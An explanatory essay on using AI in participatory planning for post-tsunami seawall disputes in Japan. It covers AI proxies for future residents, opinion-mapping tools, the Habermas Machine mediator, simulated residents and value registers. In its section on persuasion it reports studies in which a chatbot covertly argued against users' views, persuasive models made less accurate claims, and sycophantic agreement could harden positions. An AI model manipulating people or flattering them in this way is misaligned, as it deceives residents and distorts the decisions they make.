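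The Japanese paper *EVの未来のデザインのためのAIを活用した生成的プロトタイピング手法の検討* (Yaegashi and Nonoyama, 2025) proposes having AI create "a person who does not yet exist", who narrates daily life in a future society to help designers of electric cars. Misjudging future residents is harder to correct than misjudging car buyers, because a town can't replace its wall as easily as a car company can change what it sells.

Scheuermann and Aristidou, in *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?* (2024), use the term "AI Voice" for systems that represent those who can't speak for themselves, including future generations, animals and nature. According to a summary by Stanford PACS, they accept that models are biased but think expert involvement, transparency and better public understanding of AI can reduce the problem. These measures should help people notice bias, but they can't supply the usual evidence of it, which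 is a difference between the model's output and the stated views of the people it represents.

*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes two roles for an AI representative, delegate and trustee. Researchers usually judge it as a delegate, by how well it predicts people's survey answers or votes. A trustee instead acts in people's best interests, even if they would currently choose something else. A model can act as a delegate for living residents because its predictions can be checked against their answers. Unborn residents have no answers to predict, so a model can only act as their trustee, and its idea of their interests comes from its training and instructions.

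Murai faced the same lack of evidence. He said in July 2013 that nobody could tell in five years who had been right about the walls, and that people could judge him when the next Level 1 tsunami came. That tsunami would be a fair test of whether the walls save lives, but it would not show whether the people living behind them thought the protection was worth losing the shore.

Some parts of what an AI proxy says can be tested sooner:

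| What to test | How | What would count against the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Who it claims to be | Compare it with forecasts of who will live there | It portrays a fisher where most incomers will be renters with other jobs |
| The facts it relies on | Check them against population, sea-level and upkeep estimates | It assumes a full school in a town that is losing its children |
| Whether it has a stable view | Reword the request, or say that the other side commissioned it | It wants the wall for the prefecture and the beach for the district |
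| Whether it can predict at all | Give it a town's records up to 1980 and ask what residents wanted in 2010 | Its answers don't match surveys from 2010 |

The last test is flawed because current models were trained on text about the 2011 tsunami and much of what followed. Researchers would need a model trained only on older text, or unpublished survey results. Even a good score would show accuracy over only 30 years. After the 1933 tsunami, a proxy for the people of 2010 would have had to predict that children from the higher ground in Iwate would marry and move down to family land by the sea.

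A proxy that passes these tests can still be wrong about what people will value, so an advisor should use it to raise arguments, not to count support. If a simulated resident of 2060 complains about the cost of maintaining the wall, engineers can estimate that cost and use the estimate to judge the complaint. The advisor should also simulate people in 2060 who disagree with one another, including someone who rents a cheap house behind the wall and someone who left because of it. It should never present the number of simulated people beside the number of living people who answered a survey, because it can generate 10,000 as easily as two.

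## AI summaries, mediators and simulated residents

A district's current residents, unlike those of 2060, can read what an AI system writes on their behalf and tell the city where it is wrong. The system represents them if its output depends on what they said and they can correct it, but replaces them if it supplies opinions they never gave. Some techniques can do either, depending on how the commissioner sets them up.

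### How software groups opinions

In Polis, an open-source tool for large online discussions, participants write short statements and others vote to agree, disagree or pass. The software places people who voted alike near one another on a map and divides the map into a few opinion groups. It then lists the statements the groups disagree on and those they all support. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) write in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that such tools can handle large numbers of people but capture little of the reasoning behind a vote.

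The groups matter because a simple total can hide a small one. Suppose 100 people vote on two statements about a wall, and the software finds a group of 90 and a group of 10:

| Statement | Agree in group of 90 | Agree in group of 10 | Agree overall | Product of the two groups' rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the wall to its full height | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.09 |
| Put a gate in the wall for the harbour | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

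The first statement has more support overall. But Polis can also rank statements by roughly the product of the groups' rates of agreement (Small et al., 2021, *Polis*), and the gate then scores much higher. This protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a separate group, and five fishing families could easily be placed in a larger one.

A language model can sort residents' comments by topic and write a paragraph about each topic in minutes, but no resident wrote the sentences in those paragraphs.

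### Bowling Green, Tokyo and Iwate

Warren County, Kentucky, whose main city is Bowling Green, used both methods to plan for growth through 2050. Over about a month in early 2025, 7,890 people contributed 3,940 ideas and cast 1,034,868 votes on them, according to the public report, *We Asked. You answered*. County News' *AI-powered town hall gives thousands a voice in county planning* reports that fewer than 200 people usually attend the county's meetings. Google's Jigsaw unit used its Gemini-based Sensemaker tool to sort the ideas and draft summaries. The public report marks the AI-written passages and advises readers to verify conclusions before using them for decisions.

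The number of participants equalled about one in ten residents of the city, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*, or one in twenty residents of the county, though people who only worked or spent time in the county could also join. On average, each person voted on about 131 ideas and each idea received about 263 votes, so an idea's agreement rate usually reflects the votes of a few hundred people who chose to take part.

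Moderators also decided which ideas people could vote on. Horowitz (2025), in *BG 2050*, reported shortly before the end that they had cut about 5,500 statements to nearly 3,500, mainly because of repetition. Removing repeats saves people from voting on the same idea repeatedly, but two similar comments can differ in an important condition, as the two opinions "in favour" of the wall at Tanaka-hama did.

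Sam Ford, whose firm helped run the exercise, told StateScoop that a high proportion of the statements had at least 80 percent agreement. An overall rate like this can still hide a small group that strongly objects. People also agree more easily on the need for more family activities than on a plan under which some residents would lose their homes.

Eight groups of volunteers then combined the votes with their own brainstorming. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) lists nine priorities, starting with a shared story about the region, attracting new kinds of talent and supporting young companies. The public report had highlighted grocery stores, sidewalks, flooding and traffic on one busy road. The plan does include the riverfront and infrastructure. Volunteers were entitled to add their own ideas, but the list doesn't separate the public's priorities from theirs. The strategic plan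 is now the basis for the county's new comprehensive plan.

In Japan, officials call this kind of exercise "broad listening". The Tokyo Metropolitan Government used AI to group, summarise and map 27,915 opinions for its 2050 strategy, then reorganised its policy areas based on the results, including adding one for young people. It described everyone who wrote in as a citizen of Tokyo, wherever they lived. When it later invited formal comments on the draft strategy, it received only 261 submissions, which it divided into 582 points. It published replies to individual points, although it told someone who asked for a children's centre in the west of Tokyo only that the comment would serve as a future reference. The formal round covered far fewer people than the AI analysis but made it easier to see what officials did with a comment.

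Iwate, the prefecture where Akahama won its lower seawall, has also tried the method. Iwate Prefecture's *県民の多様な声の可視化をAIで支援する『ブロードリスニング』の検証結果について* reports on a trial analysis of comments from workshops on happiness and from schoolchildren. These subjects are less contentious than a seawall, so they are a sensible place to start but a weak test of how the method handles a dispute.

In a rebuilding dispute, every sentence of an AI summary should link to the comments behind it, and each comment should be traceable to a real person, though the public doesn't need to know that person's name. Doug Gorman, Warren County's chief executive, valued not knowing who had written what, because it made him judge each idea on its merits. But the organisers stored no demographic data, so nobody can now check how many people took part from the groups volunteers had tried to recruit in soup kitchens, at flea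 markets and among Burmese refugees. A city could keep addresses and ages in a separate, protected file and publish only totals.

### Views that summaries leave out

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measures how well summaries by 18 language models cover the opinions they summarize. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States on ten questions and asked another 4,500 people to rate AI-written summaries. They used the ratings to train a model that scores from 0 to 1 how well a summary captures a particular person's opinion.

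To study people with minority views more closely, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes life. Every model's summaries scored lower for people who believed that most Americans disagreed with them, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, and these scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average. For opinions picked at random, the difference was at most 0.002.

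These gaps are small in absolute terms, though the largest is about as large as the gap in overall quality between the best and worst of the 18 models. The scoring model agrees only moderately with human raters, so the exact sizes are uncertain. An average also can't show whether every minority opinion became a little vaguer or a few disappeared completely. The second would be much worse for the people who held those opinions.

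The two kinds of minority hardly overlapped. People who felt alone often wrote hesitantly but said what many others said, while people with unusual reasons often didn't realise they were unusual. A rebuilding plan can depend on those unusual reasons. Some people in Akahama wanted a lower wall because the old one had blocked their view of the tsunami. A summary that listed safety as the reason for high walls and scenery as the reason for low ones would have left out their best argument.

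One alternative is to select a few comments that people wrote. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares ways of doing this and points out a weakness in justified representation, the guarantee that a report represents large groups. If two very popular comments already satisfy it, the other five in a seven-comment report can be anything. The stricter, balanced version prevents this but may still select comments that repeat one another. Using real comments avoids misquoting anyone, but they rarely explain how one person's idea relates to another's, so a good report would probably include both comments and AI summaries.

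Residents need a right to correct the summary, whatever form it takes. Before officials see it, the advisor should show each person the sentence that covers their comment, or tell them that none does. The person could then mark the sentence as wrong or their comment as missing. If the advisor keeps its wording, the objection should appear beside it. Often only the person who made an unusual argument can tell that the summary left it out, and officials are unlikely to notice the omission among thousands of comments.

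### The Habermas Machine

A mediator has a harder job than a summariser, because it looks for something that people with different opinions can all accept. The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five. Each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, took about 15 minutes:

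1. Each person writes an opinion in private.
2. One language model writes many candidate statements for the group, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them.
3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select statements for the group to see. People then rank these themselves, and the winner goes forward.
4. Each person writes a private critique of the winning statement.
5. The machine writes revised statements that take the critiques into account. People rank these and finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

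The voting rule prevents near-duplicates from splitting the vote, which matters when one model writes dozens of similar candidates. Tessler, Evans and colleagues give the Schulze method as an example. In a cycle like the one in the bay with 100 households, this method drops the narrowest majority, the 60 households that prefer relocation to the high wall. The high wall would then win, whereas the Borda count would pick a different option. The parties should therefore know which rule their mediator uses.

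To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers had one member of each of 75 groups write the group's statement and offered a bonus for every statement the others liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The lead was modest, and the human mediators were amateurs who had no round of critiques. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

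The critiques helped. People preferred the revised statement in about two-thirds of cases, and revisions that used their critiques beat revisions that ignored them.

Group members' views also moved closer together. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side, so a three-to-two split scores 20. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 23 to 39 percent. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions showed no such change. However, groups also converged when a human mediator wrote the preferred statement, so the effect may come more from private mediation than from AI.

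The treatment of dissenters is the most relevant result for a divided town. In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29 percent of members, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. After the critiques the weight rose to 0.36, more than their share. But people's own positions shifted more often toward the majority, which grew in roughly 30 percent of the rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent. A dissenter's view could therefore gain weight in the statement even as fewer people in the group held it.

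### Criticisms of the mediator

Some critics think agreement is the wrong target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several of them, including Volpe (2025), who argues that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organised around reaching consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández (2025), who argues that the choices of target, training data and voting rule each reflect an opinion about what deliberation is for. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. This is a reasonable answer when the statement does so, but training a model to win endorsement does not specifically reward a clear account of a conflict over a pleasant one.

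*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) also points out that the machine gives participants no information, which leaves mistaken beliefs uncorrected. At Oda-no-hama, a group that wrongly believed the 11.8 m wall would protect houses could have agreed on a statement supporting it. Citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts first, and a planning mediator would need to give participants at least the flood maps and the assumptions behind them.

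Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that the method might produce bland statements for a large population, and that it would be hard to check whether a statement summarizing 1,000 opinions included invented ones. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 groups of ten, finding common ground within each group, and then combining the groups' statements ten at a time. Residents could inspect the result at every level.

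This makes errors easier to find, but the seating could greatly change how a minority's view is represented. If 100 fishers sit together at ten tables, ten statements will express their view. If one fisher sits at each of 100 tables, the view may appear only as a subordinate clause in each statement and be left out at the next level. A town that uses this method should try several seatings and report whether the result changes.

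The second model could also cause unfairness if it predicts rankings less accurately for people who write little or use a dialect, as many older residents of a fishing town might. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest showing people the rankings the model predicts for them and letting them correct these during the discussion. This applies the right of correction to votes as well as words, and it should be a condition of using such a mediator in a real dispute.

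### Agreeing on a statement and agreeing on a wall

A group can settle a disagreement about wording by adding a clause. "The district needs protection from tsunamis and access to its harbour" would probably satisfy nearly everyone in Shibitachi, whether they wanted a wall of 5 m or 9.9 m. But agreeing on that statement wouldn't settle the wall's height, and the wall would still stand on land that someone owns.

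People can also endorse the same words and mean different things, as residents and officials at Oda-no-hama did with "original height". A mediator for a rebuilding dispute should attach a drawing to every statement, showing the wall's position and its height above the ground, and ask people to rank each statement together with its drawing. It should also list what each household would lose. Fewer people would presumably endorse the statements, but the commissioner would know what they had endorsed.

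Participants in the experiments had little at stake. They spent an hour on questions such as Brexit or the retirement age, and nothing was built or demolished as a result. Their views on Brexit still did not shift, perhaps because they were already entrenched. Rebuilding disputes may be more like Brexit in this respect than like the questions on which views did shift.

They also never spoke to one another, whereas residents and officials at the Uranohama roundtable worked through the plan face to face. Privacy is useful because people can admit a doubt without their neighbours hearing it, but BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic participation.

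### Simulated residents

*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and delegates the discussion itself to AI representatives, arguing that faster mediators don't save participants any effort because people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. This is a problem for a family that has already filled in three questionnaires about its plot. An AI still represents a resident if it argues from the resident's own instructions and the resident can reject its concessions, but it gradually replaces the resident once they stop checking what it does.

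Simulated residents can be replacements for real ones from the start, not based on any particular person. *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning* (Zhou et al., 2024) describes a method in which one language-model agent acts as a planner and thousands of others act as residents with different profiles. The planner drafts a land-use plan, the simulated residents discuss it, and the planner revises it. To save effort, only some residents speak in each round while the rest listen. In tests on two areas of Beijing, the method's plans did better than human experts' plans on access to services and ecology, and better than other methods on residents' satisfaction and inclusion.

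The results on access and ecology are useful because anyone can check on a map how far homes are from a clinic or a park. The satisfaction scores are for simulated residents, so they can't show that people in those areas would have liked the plans. The method could help a planner notice, before the first public meeting, that a draft has no clinic within walking distance of the housing for older people.

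*Large Language Models That Replace Human Participants Can Harmfully Misportray and Flatten Identity Groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) explains why models tend to misrepresent the people they stand in for. Online text seldom records who wrote it, so a model answering as a blind person may repeat what sighted people say about blindness. Training also rewards likely answers, so a model asked to play a hundred members of a group tends to give a hundred similar answers. The researchers found both problems when they compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. Changing the prompts and settings reduced the problems but did not remove them.

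Richer information about each person helps in some tests. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The resulting agents predicted people's answers to a standard social survey 85 percent as accurately as the people repeated their own answers two weeks later. Peng and colleagues (2025) had less success in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*, which used 19 new studies to compare people with stand-ins built from detailed data about them. The correlation between a person's answers and their stand-in's averaged only about 0.2, and the stand-ins' answers varied less than people's.

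The tests use different questions and score accuracy differently, so they don't directly contradict each other. A choice between building a wall and moving uphill is closer to what the new studies tested, because most people have never answered a question like it. If a city can interview a resident for two hours, it can ask about the wall directly during the interview.

Simulated answers will be most tempting where real ones are missing. Suppose 60 of a district's 100 households answer a survey, 32 for a low wall and 28 for a high one. The other 40 are mostly older tenants. The advisor has a language model answer for them, and 34 of the 40 simulated tenants choose the high wall because the model associates that choice with older people. The combined count is 62 to 38 for the high wall. If the real tenants would have split 22 to 18 for the high wall, the district was tied. The advisor would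 have reported a clear majority based on a stereotype, and no tenant could object because the simulated answers weren't attributed to anyone in particular.

Simulated votes should therefore never be added to a tally, even with a label, because readers will remember the total. The advisor should report 32, 28 and 40 unknown, and the city should find the tenants and ask them. Simulated residents, including those representing people not yet born, can still test whether a questionnaire is confusing or suggest an objection for planners to check. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) similarly argue that AI should help people find information and express their views, but leave them to justify those views to others and change their own minds, since deliberation benefits only those who take part.

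### When an explanation persuades

Even an AI advisor that counts only real people's views can change those views before counting them. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Secret persuasion has looked much weaker than open persuasion. *Eight Weeks of Stealth AI Persuasion Has Little Effect on Political Views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

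This suggests that the first concern for a planning advisor should be open persuasion, such as a prefecture inviting residents to talk to its advisor about why the wall is necessary. The small effect of covert persuasion is reassuring, but it may not carry over to planning, because people hear about economic policy from many sources, while an advisor may be a resident's only source on how deep the water would be on their street.

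A city also can't solve the problem by telling the advisor to stick to facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people. The models persuaded people largely by supplying many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Enríquez and colleagues warn of another risk, sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with its user. It could harden each side's position if the advisor told every resident that their objection was a good one.

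Residents need explanations to form an informed preference, so some influence is unavoidable and some of it is good. For example, a woman might drop her support for a high wall after learning that it wouldn't protect her house. The commissioner can have residents write down their opinions before and after they talk to the advisor, and keep both versions, to look for signs of whether they learned something or were merely swayed. The report would then show how many people changed their minds after using the prefecture's system. If many did, the district's advisor should get to explain the same facts, and a change that survives both explanations is better evidence of learning. The Habermas Machine's developers ran a broadly similar check, looking for a link between slanted group statements and people's changes of opinion, and found none.

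### Keeping disagreement on the record

Most of these tools treat disagreement as something to reduce. In *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026), Rashid Mushkani, a researcher in Montréal, proposes that cities keep it as evidence. The paper applies pluralistic alignment to AI systems that score streets or generate pictures of public spaces. Pluralistic alignment means designing AI to represent differing values without merging them into one target.

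The proposal draws on work with community organisations. In one study, 12 people rated pictures of 20 streets alone and then discussed them in groups. Discussion led some of them to reinterpret a criterion or notice other details, so the groups' ratings were not simply averages of the individual ones. Participants agreed more about visible features than about whether a street was inclusive, and some differences remained after discussion.

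In another study, residents compared pictures from an image generator with pictures from a version tuned to local people's preferences:

| Residents' choice | Comparisons | Share of all | Share of those with a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned version | 700 | 33% | 70% |
| Original version | 300 | 14% | 30% |
| Neutral | 1,100 | 52% | – |

A developer could truthfully report that residents preferred the tuned version by 70 to 30. Mushkani also reports the neutral answers and argues that they limit what the city can claim. Neutral answers were more common when two pictures looked alike or when the picture lacked the necessary context, so they don't necessarily mean that values conflict. All 2,100 comparisons came from only 25 people, so the shares are less certain than the number of comparisons suggests. Even so, a survey on two wall designs should publish the "no preference" answers, because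 a town where half the people have no preference can give more weight to those who have one.

AI-generated images can also introduce value judgements. Some requests for safe public spaces produced images with police in them, which would not make everyone feel safer. An image generator asked for a "safe" harbour might draw a tall wall, and residents would then be discussing a wall that nobody had proposed.

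Mushkani wants each city to keep a value register, a dated public record that separates the criteria people have agreed how to measure from those still contested. For a seawall, the depth of water on a street could be listed as agreed once people accept the assumptions behind it. The worth of a sea view would be listed as contested, and no AI system could include it in a single score without separate approval. A disagreement log would record the reasons for disagreement that remained after discussion. Such a log might have spared Naiwan's residents some of the criticism they received in 2018.

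The proposal in Mushkani's doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI* (2026), extends the right of correction from a person's own comment to the whole system. It includes rights to contest how a system represents people and to take part with real power. Standing groups of residents would update the register and could recommend pausing a system, while council committees would authorise important changes to its use.

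No city has yet shown that these arrangements work in a dispute. They could be slow, and the residents with time to sit on a standing group may not be typical. Someone must still choose a plan even when every disagreement has been recorded, and Mushkani acknowledges the danger of paralysis if people have no way to negotiate. A rebuilding city would need to set a date for the decision, and any pause would have to come before construction starts, because officials can withdraw a misleading map much more easily than they can remove a seawall.
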